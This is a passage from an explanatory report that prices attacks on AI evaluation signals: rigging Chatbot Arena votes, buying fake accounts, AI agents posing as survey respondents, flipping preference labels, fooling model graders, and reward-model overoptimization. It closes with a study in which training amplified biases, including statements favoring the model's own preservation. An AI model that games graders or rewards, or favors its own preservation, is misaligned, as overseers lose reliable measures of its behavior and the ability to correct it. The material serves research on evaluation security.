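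The equivalence is less exact on a live site, where some pairs meet far more often than others. The weakness also depends on disagreement among voters. If a single set of scores could predict every matchup correctly, adding C would not change the order of A and B, given enough votes. No such scores exist in the example, because A always beats C but loses to B, which beats C only 55% of the time.

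Fleisig and colleagues tested whether such effects already occur without an attacker by removing whole families of models from a public Arena dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Including or excluding one family moved some unrelated models by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random produced only part of this movement.

### Gains of 15, 20 and 45 places

Fleisig and colleagues then simulated several attacks on the same dataset, limiting most of them to about 10,000 added votes, or 10% of the total. They assumed the attacker could identify the models. In a separate test, their identification methods were right more than 80% of the time for most open models on their most confident predictions. For commercial models, the methods were right only 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

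The voting strategy that takes the most computation recalculates the ranking before each vote. It raised one model by 20 places and 23 of the 55 models by more than ten. A simpler strategy without recalculation raised models by up to 15 places, but it brought 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the first. A gain of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the dataset.

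Two other attacks need no false votes. One changes the mix of prompts on which people vote, and the other adds more models to the leaderboard. Each raised some models by up to 15 places, although adding models more often raised them by one to seven. As few as 500 extra prompts changed some ranks. Every vote on those prompts can be a sincere judgment of the two answers, so a cost estimate that counts only false votes would again be zero.

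Combining the two attacks raised one model by 45 places in a 55-model table. This was an extreme case, as only nine models gained more than ten places with the combined attack, fewer than did with false votes alone.

Fleisig and colleagues also tested whether a larger dataset gives more protection. They varied its size from 25% to 200% of the original and kept the attacker's share at about 10%. The gain in rank stayed nearly constant, so the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the dataset's size.

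This result is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers made datasets larger than the original by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 votes, which leaves the gaps between models about the same. With fixed gaps, the Bradley-Terry formula itself implies that the number of votes needed grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. A real leaderboard also adds new models as it grows, and these can score between existing models and narrow the gaps.

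If the 2% figure held for the text leaderboard of November 2026, raising a model two or three places would take about 185,000 votes. Only about 870 of those votes would involve the target model if all models appeared equally often. Fleisig and colleagues expect their attacks to be feasible on Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, which have around 100,000 votes. They expect attacks on the text leaderboard to take many more votes.

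### Close rivals as a measure of depth

The attacks worked much better on some models than on others. To find out why, Fleisig and colleagues regressed each model's largest gain on 11 of its characteristics, including its rank, its number of votes and the gap to the next model. For voting attacks, the strongest predictor was what they call "Elo density", the number of models with scores up to 50 points higher. Its coefficient was more than four times as large as the next largest. Elo density was also the strongest predictor when the attacker added models, but the third strongest when the attacker changed the prompts.

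Elo density can serve as part of a measure of depth, which for a leaderboard rank is the number of votes needed to gain a place:

votes per place = votes per point × points per place

The number of votes needed to gain a point depends mainly on how many votes the model already has. Moving up a place takes fewer points when rivals' scores are close together, because the model only needs enough points to reach the next score. In a market, by contrast, a crowded order book makes the price harder to move, because a buyer has to pay for every offer on the way up.

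The number of votes needed to gain one place can vary widely within one leaderboard, as it did in November 2026. The 15th model was 11 points behind the sixth. If it had the average 43,000 votes and had won half of them, about 1,400 more wins would lift it nine places, at roughly 160 votes per place. Moving from sixth to first would take about 3,200 more wins, at about 650 per place. These figures assume opponents of equal strength. Wins against weaker models raise the score less, so an attacker who has to accept random opponents would need more votes.

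The regression doesn't prove that density causes the larger gains. A model in third place can have at most two models above it, so it has both a low density and little room to rise. Density and gains would therefore be correlated even if density had no effect. The regression also explains the largest gain under a fixed budget, not the number of votes per place. It accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in gains from voting among the same 55 models the researchers used to fit it.

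### Removing two votes

A model's lead can be small enough for its rank to change without any attacker. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few existing votes they would have to delete to change the leader. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they used influence estimates to pick the votes that mattered most, deleted them and recalculated the ranking exactly.

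In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, deleting two changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. Both deleted votes recorded losses by the second-place version to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

Such upsets count for more in the Bradley-Terry formula because a loss pulls a model's score down in proportion to its predicted chance of winning. The pull is 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent and 0.95 for a loss to one the model should beat 95% of the time. One careless vote in a lopsided battle can therefore count nearly twice as much as a considered vote in a close one.

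Other rankings varied widely:

| Ranking | Judges | Deletions that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
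| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Each figure is an upper bound. Neither human nor AI judges gave consistently more stable rankings.

MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully written questions, was far more stable than the others. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and its questions are the likely reasons. Its stability may also come from comparing only six models, which leaves more room for wide gaps between them, since they found that rankings are more stable where the gaps are wider. The basketball result also suggests that gaps matter, because there the winner of each game is not in doubt. Deleting 17 of the 109,892 games is still enough to change the top team, presumably because the best two are so close.

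The researchers changed the leader by searching the whole dataset for the most influential votes and deleting two. An outsider can only add votes, so the result does not show that an attacker could take first place with two. It matters more for the leaderboard's operator, who could change the leader through a routine decision about which votes to filter out as careless. Publishing margins of error only partly helps, because in some arenas deleting a small number of votes also meant that a model was no longer the only one ranked first after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

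### The live leaderboard

None of these studies involved casting false votes on the live site, and all of them use older data, mostly about models from 2023 and 2024. The simulations also leave out most of the site's defenses. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users when Huang, Nasr and colleagues did their work, and it was adding logins and further checks. In a January 2025 note in that paper, the operators wrote that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard, but they may have missed some.

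Arena's text leaderboard now has more than five times as many votes as the dataset used in the two studies from January 2025, and Arena counts over 82 million votes across all its leaderboards. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began in May to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into battles. It had been converting 10% of these chats, which meaningfully increased the number of votes per day.

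The new votes favored the model on the left of the screen and models from the same company as the one the visitor had just been using. Arena added a correction for each bias to its calculation. Without such corrections, thousands of honest votes with a common bias could shift a score just as false votes do.

A large total number of votes on the leaderboard does little to protect a new model's score from manipulation. Models can enter the ranking with as few as 1,000 votes, though Arena usually waits for more. If a model with 1,000 votes has won half of them against equal opponents, 21 false votes raise its score by seven points, compared with about 880 for a model with 43,000 votes. Arena's software now reweights the data for models with few battles, which may change these figures.

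The effect on a new model fades as honest votes arrive. Once the model has 10,000 of them, the same 21 false votes add only 0.7 points. An attacker who wants a high rank during the week of a product launch therefore needs far fewer votes than one who wants to keep it for a year.

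## How are votes and labels converted into money?

Arena charges nothing for a vote, so a false vote costs only what the attacker spends on being able to cast it. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues divide that spending into three terms:

Cost = ⌈*N* / *m*⌉ × *a* + *N* × *c* + *p*

The attack takes *N* actions, and the site allows at most *m* from one account, so the attacker needs *N*/*m* accounts, rounded up. Each account costs *a*, each action costs *c*, and preparation has a fixed cost of *p*. An action is either a vote or any interaction with the site, depending on which the site restricts.

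### One attack at several prices

To prepare, the attacker learns to recognize the target model's answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that this costs at most $440, the price of collecting sample answers to 200 prompts from 30 models. On a site with no defenses, one account is enough and actions cost next to nothing, so the whole attack costs about $440. Arena has always had some defenses, so this figure is a baseline rather than an estimate for the real site.

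Limiting the number of interactions per account raises the cost of an attack. In the simulation, lifting Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 206,000 interactions, of which 3,127 ended in a false vote. If the site allows 100 interactions per account and a verified account costs $0.26, a typical US price, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts, costing about $536. Preparation would bring the total to about $976, excluding any cost per action.

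The total changes a great deal with the limit and the price of an account. These figures include the $440:

| Interactions allowed per account | Accounts needed | Total at $0.26 each | Total at $4.93 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 206 | $494 | $1,456 |
| 100 | 2,060 | $976 | $10,596 |
| 10 | 20,600 | $5,796 | $101,998 |
| 4 | 51,500 | $13,830 | $254,335 |

A limit of four votes would also restrict many honest visitors, who cast an average of 3.5 votes each in the records used for the simulation.

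The limit has this effect only if it covers interactions. If it covered only votes, 32 accounts would be enough, at a cost of about $8. The attack also costs less if the allowance renews. If each account may submit 100 prompts a day, an attacker who spreads the work over 30 days needs 69 accounts instead of 2,060, although honest votes keep arriving during that time.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues also consider a rule under which the site rejects or discounts previously used prompts. The attacker would then have to prepare separately for each prompt, at about $2.20 each. The rule adds about $6,900 to the cost of the attack if it applies only to prompts that end in a vote, and about $453,000 if it applies to every prompt. The added cost therefore differs 66-fold for the same number of false votes. The rule would do less to stop the target model's own developer, who can recognize the model's answers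 more easily than an outsider can.

An attacker could also pay people to vote by hand. The researchers concede that it would be almost impossible to stop someone who could afford this, because the votes would come from real users. If each interaction took a minute, 206,000 of them would take 3,433 hours and cost about $34,000 at $10 an hour.

### What a fake account costs

The $0.26 comes from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of verifying fake accounts on more than 500 platforms. Many platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for customers and charge for each one.

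*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a year of the index's data, up to July 2025. It identifies 17 vendors and focuses on the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses four of these at a time and keeps the others in reserve. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of a verification in five countries: $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification.

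An attacker will buy verifications using phone numbers from the cheapest country a platform accepts, so that country's price determines how much protection the platform gets. If Arena verified accounts by phone and accepted British numbers, the 2,060 accounts would cost $206. Accepting only Japanese numbers would raise the cost to more than $10,000 but exclude nearly all of Arena's users.

List prices understate the cost of a working account. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM, because platforms now block many of the virtual numbers that businesses buy in bulk. If a buyer pays for failed attempts too, a 21% success rate raises the cost per working account from $0.26 to $1.24, and the 2,060 accounts cost about $2,550.

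Vendors keep millions of verifications in stock for the United States and the United Kingdom, so an order for 2,060 would probably not raise the price, though a much larger one may. The team examined prices on eight social media platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections and found that they rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. It found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram.

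The researchers think this is because Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so anyone who wants to influence a country's voters needs local numbers. On Facebook, an account registered in one country can post about another's election without most readers noticing. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not see who was buying. Even if influence campaigns caused the whole increase, a 15% price rise is small for a national election.

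A buyer can also rent activity from accounts that somebody else maintains. In a test described in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-affiliated research center, bought fake engagement on seven platforms. According to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, it received more than 100,000 units, such as likes, from over 30,000 accounts for about €252, or about a quarter of a cent per unit. Four weeks later, most of the accounts and engagement remained on most platforms.

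Rented activity costs more when it takes more effort. An earlier study that Dek co-wrote found that about €10 bought either 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post. A comment therefore cost about five cents, 450 times as much as a view. A vote on Arena requires a written prompt, so it resembles a comment more than a view. At five cents each, 206,000 interactions would cost about €10,300.

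### Survey answers at five cents

Unlike public leaderboards, online surveys pay people to take part. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to answer surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions that survey companies use to catch bots and careless respondents. The agent completed a typical survey for about $0.05.

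Westwood then calculated how many such answers would have changed the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents and showed a close race. If one candidate leads by 49% to 48% among 1,600 people, the gap is 16 people, so adding 17 supporters of the other candidate reverses it. Changing the leader would have taken 10 to 52 added answers, depending on the poll, and moving the new result beyond the poll's margin of error would have taken 55 to 97.

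Changing the leader takes 10 to 52 false answers, which cost $0.50 to $2.60 at five cents each. But a standard survey pays $1.50, so the attacker makes a net $1.45 per answer, or about $75 for 52 answers. The formula for Arena omits this income, and including it can make the cost of manipulation negative.

The five cents covers only the action, though. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would also have to create accounts and be selected for the survey. Polls that let anyone join are the most exposed, while those that recruit people by postal address are probably immune.

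Random selection alone could multiply the number of accounts an attacker needs. Suppose a survey company has 100,000 members and picks 1,600 at random. An attacker would need about 625 to 3,250 accounts to expect 10 to 52 places in the sample. Those accounts would cost between $163 and $845 at the US phone-verification price. Accounts that can pass a survey company's other checks probably cost more.

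Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) focus on these missing costs in *Reply to Westwood*. They accept that an AI agent can complete a survey when given the link, but argue that Westwood did not show that an agent can join a survey platform, build a believable history, and keep taking part without detection. Platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch track each member's identity, devices and behavior over time, and look for unusual patterns across surveys.

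They also argue that researchers have confused such agents with people who use AI to help write their own answers. For example, in a 2024 survey that Westwood cites, 34.3% of respondents in a Prolific sample said they had used AI on open-ended questions, but that isn't evidence that a third of them were bots.

They also object that Westwood withheld the code. Westwood published the code for generating and analyzing the answers but withheld the scripts that submit them to a survey website. Outsiders can therefore check much of the experiment, but not the point in dispute, which is how well the complete system would survive on a real platform.

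*Reply to Westwood* has a commercial conflict of interest, since one of its authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's study, rejected the reply in May 2026. The reply's main objection is still sound, because the evidence supports five cents as the cost of an answer but doesn't show what a lasting, trusted account costs. Rothschild and colleagues don't estimate that cost either.

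### What a preference label costs

Developers pay for preference labels much as survey companies pay for answers, but the wages can be far higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported in October 2026 that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a pseudonymous former journalist who found Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

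To turn an hourly wage into the price of a label, one needs to know how long a label takes. At an assumed five minutes per comparison, the wages are:

| Hourly wage | One label | 500 labels | 8,040 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | $3.75 | $1,875 | $30,150 |
| $400 | $33.33 | $16,667 | $268,000 |

The last column is 5% of the largest dataset in Kusaka and colleagues' experiments. Other feedback takes much longer. On Katya's first project, workers spent several hours per task writing a question, an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria for judging it. At $45 an hour, a three-hour task costs $135.

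An attacker doesn't have to spend any of these sums. A hired rater who flips 500 labels is paid the $1,875. The wage is better seen as the developer's cost of honest labels, which matters when the developer tries to dilute the false ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 evenly split comparisons, 500 flips create a 55% preference for apologies. Bringing that down to 51% would take another 40,000 honest comparisons and cost $150,000. Paying someone to repeat all 10,000 would cost $37,500, but the developer would still have to decide whom to believe when the labels disagreed.

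A rater who flips labels risks losing income from future work. Suppose a rater expects to earn $5,400 from a project over six weeks and has a 10% chance of losing it all for flipping labels. The expected loss is $540. Insecure work weakens this deterrent, because a rater who expects the project to be cancelled anyway has less to lose from cheating. Katya's first project, for example, stopped without warning two days after she started, and the company cancelled it a few days later.

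### Rented rater accounts

Someone a data vendor would not hire may still be able to work through another person's account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. In one arrangement, the owner of a US or European account hires someone in another country, usually in the Global South, to do the tasks, and the two split the wage. Briefly's *AI training is booming* cites a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted it. The main AI training companies ban the practice and say they have safeguards against it.

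When an account's owner and the person labeling through it split the wage, the owner's share is effectively rent. If they divide a $45 hourly wage equally, the account costs $22.50 an hour, but the labeler still earns the other $22.50, so an attacker could rent an account at no net cost. Buying an account outright requires money in advance, and sellers of "verified" accounts may be swindling buyers.

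The people in these arrangements seem to want wages, not influence over a model. But the arrangements still affect the cost of an attack because they weaken the vendor's control over who is labeling. If 300 raters share 160,800 comparisons equally, each handles 536, and 15 accounts are enough to flip 5% of the labels. The developer can't easily tell whether those accounts belong to 15 people or to one.

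Vendors screen and monitor their workers. Mercor required Katya to pass a background check and install monitoring software. Workers on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, can face identity checks and screen monitoring. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier with European regulators in October 2026. Scale AI rejected the allegations, and regulators have not established any wrongdoing. Such checks should make a usable rater account cost more than a phone verification, which costs a few cents or dollars.

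### Cost against gain

Whether $976 or $453,000 is a high price depends on what first place is worth to the attacker. A signal is economically secure only if corrupting it costs more than the attacker gains. The cost depends mostly on the signal and its defenses, but the gain varies from one attacker to another.

Whether a leaderboard is secure can depend on how much profit the attacking developer makes. Suppose first place raises a developer's profit by 1% for one month. A developer with an annual profit of $10 million would gain about $8,300, which is more than the attack's $976 cost, but a rule that added $453,000 to that cost would make the attack unprofitable. A developer with an annual profit of $1 billion would gain about $833,000, so the attack would be profitable even with the rule.

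The possibility of detection changes the sum. Let *G* be the gain, *C* the cost, *q* the chance that the operator detects the attack in time to prevent the gain, and *L* the further loss to an attacker who is caught. The attack loses money on average when

*C* > (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*

If an attack costs $976 and earns $100,000 when it isn't caught, and being caught carries no further loss, the operator would have to catch 99% of attacks to make them unprofitable. If being caught also costs the attacker $1 million in lost business or damages, catching 9% is enough. The risk to its reputation may deter a well-known developer more than the price of accounts does. An anonymous trader who has bet on which model will lead the ranking has much less to lose.

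The test is harder to pass when contributors are paid for the signal. In Westwood's example, *C* is negative because an answer costs $0.05 and pays $1.50, so even someone with no interest in the poll's result has a reason to submit false answers. The same applies to a rater who flips labels while collecting a wage. For these signals, security depends on detection and on what the attacker loses afterwards.

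The value of a bias trained into a model is harder to estimate. Suppose a model answers a million shopping questions a month, and a bias towards one brand wins it one extra purchase per thousand answers, at $10 profit each. The brand gains $10,000 a month for as long as the bias lasts. If the training data contain few comparisons about that kind of product, flipping a handful of labels may be enough to create the bias, and this takes less than an hour. So narrow commercial biases may fail the test most badly, although the attacker would first need access to the right comparisons.

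Some attackers have no profit to compare with the cost. A government that wants a chatbot to describe a war in its favor may be willing to spend far more than any company would earn from the same change. A cost estimate can only help show whether such an attacker can afford the attack.

### Why the figures age

AI is one of the inputs to these attacks, and its price is falling quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of graduate-level science cost about $0.30 per question in January 2025 and $0.0004 in mid-2026 (quoted from the report in Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*). The exact rate is uncertain, as *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower decline of five-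 to tenfold a year.

Westwood's estimated cost per survey should fall at roughly these rates, because answering a survey convincingly takes a roughly fixed level of ability. Five cents in October 2025 becomes about 0.4 cents a year later at Epoch AI's rate, and between half a cent and one cent at the slower rate. Westwood calls the cost comparison a snapshot in time and notes that an extra survey costs almost nothing with a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. The saving hardly affects the attacker's profit on a paid survey, which was already $1.45 of the $1.50 payment, but it matters more where nobody pays for the answers.

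The same rates shouldn't be applied to the $440, because an attacker who wants to recognize the models on a leaderboard needs answers from those particular models, at whatever their developers charge, and can't substitute a cheaper model of equal ability. Assuming a 13-fold fall each year would wrongly put the cost below $3 after two years. The estimate also assumed at most $5 per million output tokens (the pieces of text that developers bill for) and only 30 models. At the same average price, covering all 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard could raise the cost per prompt from $2.20 to as much as $31.

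Account prices depend on phone networks and laws. In April 2025, the United Kingdom became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, and the index may show how the $0.10 UK price changes once the law takes effect. A Russian ban on registering accounts for other people led vendors to suspend Russian verifications by September 2025, so the $0.08 Russian price, the lowest of the five, was no longer available when the study came out in December.

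As AI gets cheaper, accounts make up a larger share of the total cost. If software can write prompts and cast votes for a fraction of a cent, an attacker no longer needs to spend $34,000 on hired voters, and the remaining obstacles are the accounts and the operator's checks. The number of actions required also changes as a leaderboard collects votes and adds models. An estimate is therefore most useful when it lists quantities and prices separately and dates each price. Readers can then recalculate the cost of 2,060 accounts and 206,000 interactions at next year's prices, which they could not do from a total of $976 alone.

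## Can a model that grades other models be given a manipulation cost?

The cost of a leaderboard attack grows with the number of false votes, because a site can limit how many each account may cast. But a single AI model used as a grader may give millions of grades, and a flaw that makes it overrate one answer will usually make it overrate similar answers too, so an attacker has to find the flaw only once.

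### One flaw, many grades

Let *F* be the cost of finding a flaw and *c* the cost of using it once. Corrupting *n* grades then costs

Total = *F* + *cn*, or *F*/*n* + *c* per grade

Fooling a model grader is often cheap. Suppose finding a flaw takes $2,000 of work and each use of it costs a tenth of a cent. The last column of the table shows what the same number of false human judgments would cost at five cents each.

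| Corrupted grades | Total cost | Cost per grade | Human judgments at $0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0.05 |
| 1,000 | $2,001 | $2.00 | $50 |
| 100,000 | $2,100 | $0.021 | $5,000 |
| 10,000,000 | $12,000 | $0.0012 | $500,000 |

The model grader costs more to corrupt up to about 41,000 grades, and far less after that. If the developer runs the grader during training, *c* may be zero for the attacker, in which case the cost per grade falls towards zero as training continues.

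Depth is not a useful measure for such a signal. In Kyle's model, doubling a price shift quadruples its cost, but once an attacker has paid *F*, a large shift in the grades costs hardly more than a small one. The manipulation cost is therefore almost entirely *F*, which is hard to estimate. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on *F*, and once somebody publishes the flaw, *F* is close to zero for everyone else.

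The cost per grade also depends on how long the flaw lasts. If the grader gives 100,000 grades a day and the developer fixes the flaw after a week, the attacker can spread the $2,000 over at most 700,000 grades, or about 0.3 cents each. If the flaw works on only 1% of prompts, the cost is about 29 cents per grade.

### Panels of graders

A developer can also ask several models to grade each answer and take the majority verdict. With nine graders, an attacker has to fool five. If each grader has a different flaw that costs $2,000 to find, the fixed cost rises to $10,000, but it stays at $2,000 if one flaw works on all nine. How much a panel adds to the attacker's cost therefore depends on how often different models fail in the same way.

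Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after accounting for the company.

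Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such agreement does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors, ρ, was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they always err on the same items. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes for a panel of *k* models:

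Effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

For nine models this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more equally correlated models can't raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best single member on 71.8%. A panel of independent graders with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, but this shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

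The problem seems to persist in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The three models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. Ten graders, built from five smaller open models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 votes on a larger set of pairs. Hossain and colleagues warn that this measure of independent information does not predict how accurate the majority will be.

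Mixing strong and weak models helped somewhat. The frontier models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the open models' errors, and a panel of six frontier and five open models was worth 3.83 votes. The panel was more accurate than the three frontier models on a safety dataset (71.3% against 68.0%) but less accurate on the general one (91.5% against 93.3%).

These studies measure the mistakes graders make when nobody is trying to fool them. They suggest that flaws will often carry over from one model to another, but they don't give the rate. The make-up of the panel would also matter more to an attacker than its average correlation. In the mixed panel, six of the eleven models are frontier models, so a flaw that all six share decides the grade whatever the open models answer.

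Low correlation does not prove safety either. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of graders, the measured correlation can fall even as majority verdicts become less reliable.

### Distance as a second currency

Training can expose a grader's flaws even without an attacker. If a kind of answer gets a higher grade than it deserves, training makes such answers more common. The distance between the trained model and its starting version, rather than money, measures how much training this takes.

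Researchers usually measure that distance as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both versions give every answer with the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. If a model originally gives a certain kind of answer with probability *q*, making it always give that kind of answer requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/*q*). This minimum is 4.6 for answers that originally appeared once in 100 attempts, 9.2 for once in 10,000 and 13.8 for once in a million. Rare flaws therefore require a larger divergence than common ones, but not much larger.

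In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as a language model is optimized against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters, and its scores counted as the true reward. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the large model. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the true reward.

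They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, the method from Wu's experiment of picking the highest-scoring of *n* answers. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true reward *R*, relative to the starting model, followed

Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization erodes the improvement. Both depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. With best-of-*n*, the true reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. For illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.25 give these figures:

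| *d* | KL divergence | Answers sampled | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance.

The proxy's score keeps rising while the true reward falls, so the developer gets no warning from it, as with Wu's corrupted reward models. At first, answers with higher proxy scores also tend to be better, but later, more and more of the top-scoring answers are ones that the proxy overrates. Gao and colleagues show that ordinary random error can't explain the whole pattern. If the proxy's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimization would become less efficient but the true reward would never fall.

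Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning implies an infinitely steep improvement at the starting point, so it probably fails there.

KL distance is a poor common measure across training methods, although Gao and colleagues write of viewing it as "a resource to be spent". Reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. A model can also move a long way in directions that affect neither the proxy's score nor the true reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a great deal. A distance that is safe under one training method therefore can't be assumed safe under another.

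### What later work changed

The same decline appears in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true reward and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted DPO and related methods well. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the formula is less certain than the rise and fall it describes.

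Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, at least above about 2,000, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ √(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*))

*K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. The limit holds no matter how the developer fits the reward model. Once *K* passes the logarithm, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and further optimization risks lowering the true reward.

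In the most favorable case, *p* = 1, the useful distance ends at about 9.9 with 10,000 comparisons and about 14.5 with a million. The largest possible gain is only 21% higher with a million comparisons than with 10,000. Extra data protects much better against label flips, because the number of flips an attacker needs grows in proportion to the data. A distance of 9.9 is enough to make a model always give a kind of answer that it originally gave once in 10,000 attempts.

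Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true rewards. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak reward. For the smallest proxy, a logarithm fit about as well as its square root, so the experiments are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root. The experiments also used no human raters.

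### When every label is honest

RLHF often compares answers written by the model being trained. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this can corrupt the result even though no one misreports a preference.

They prepared a version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and whose worse answers tended not to. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it chose the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time when the content was otherwise similar.

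Only the preferred answer contained the word in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%, or about six pairs. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, at 36.05% and 1.31%. As in the earlier example of length and politeness, the reward model had almost no data to separate the word from quality. It later preferred answers with the word in 76.9% of pairs that were otherwise alike.

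Training with either RLHF or DPO raised the share of the model's answers containing "AI" from 19.4% to essentially 100%. Picking the best of 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. The same selection method amplified nine more harmful biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and statements favoring the model's own preservation.

Replacing the reward model didn't help. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models that preferred answers without the word when the answers were otherwise similar. Selection still made the word more common, because the answers that contained it were actually better. When the researchers made answers with and without the word equally good, the effect disappeared.

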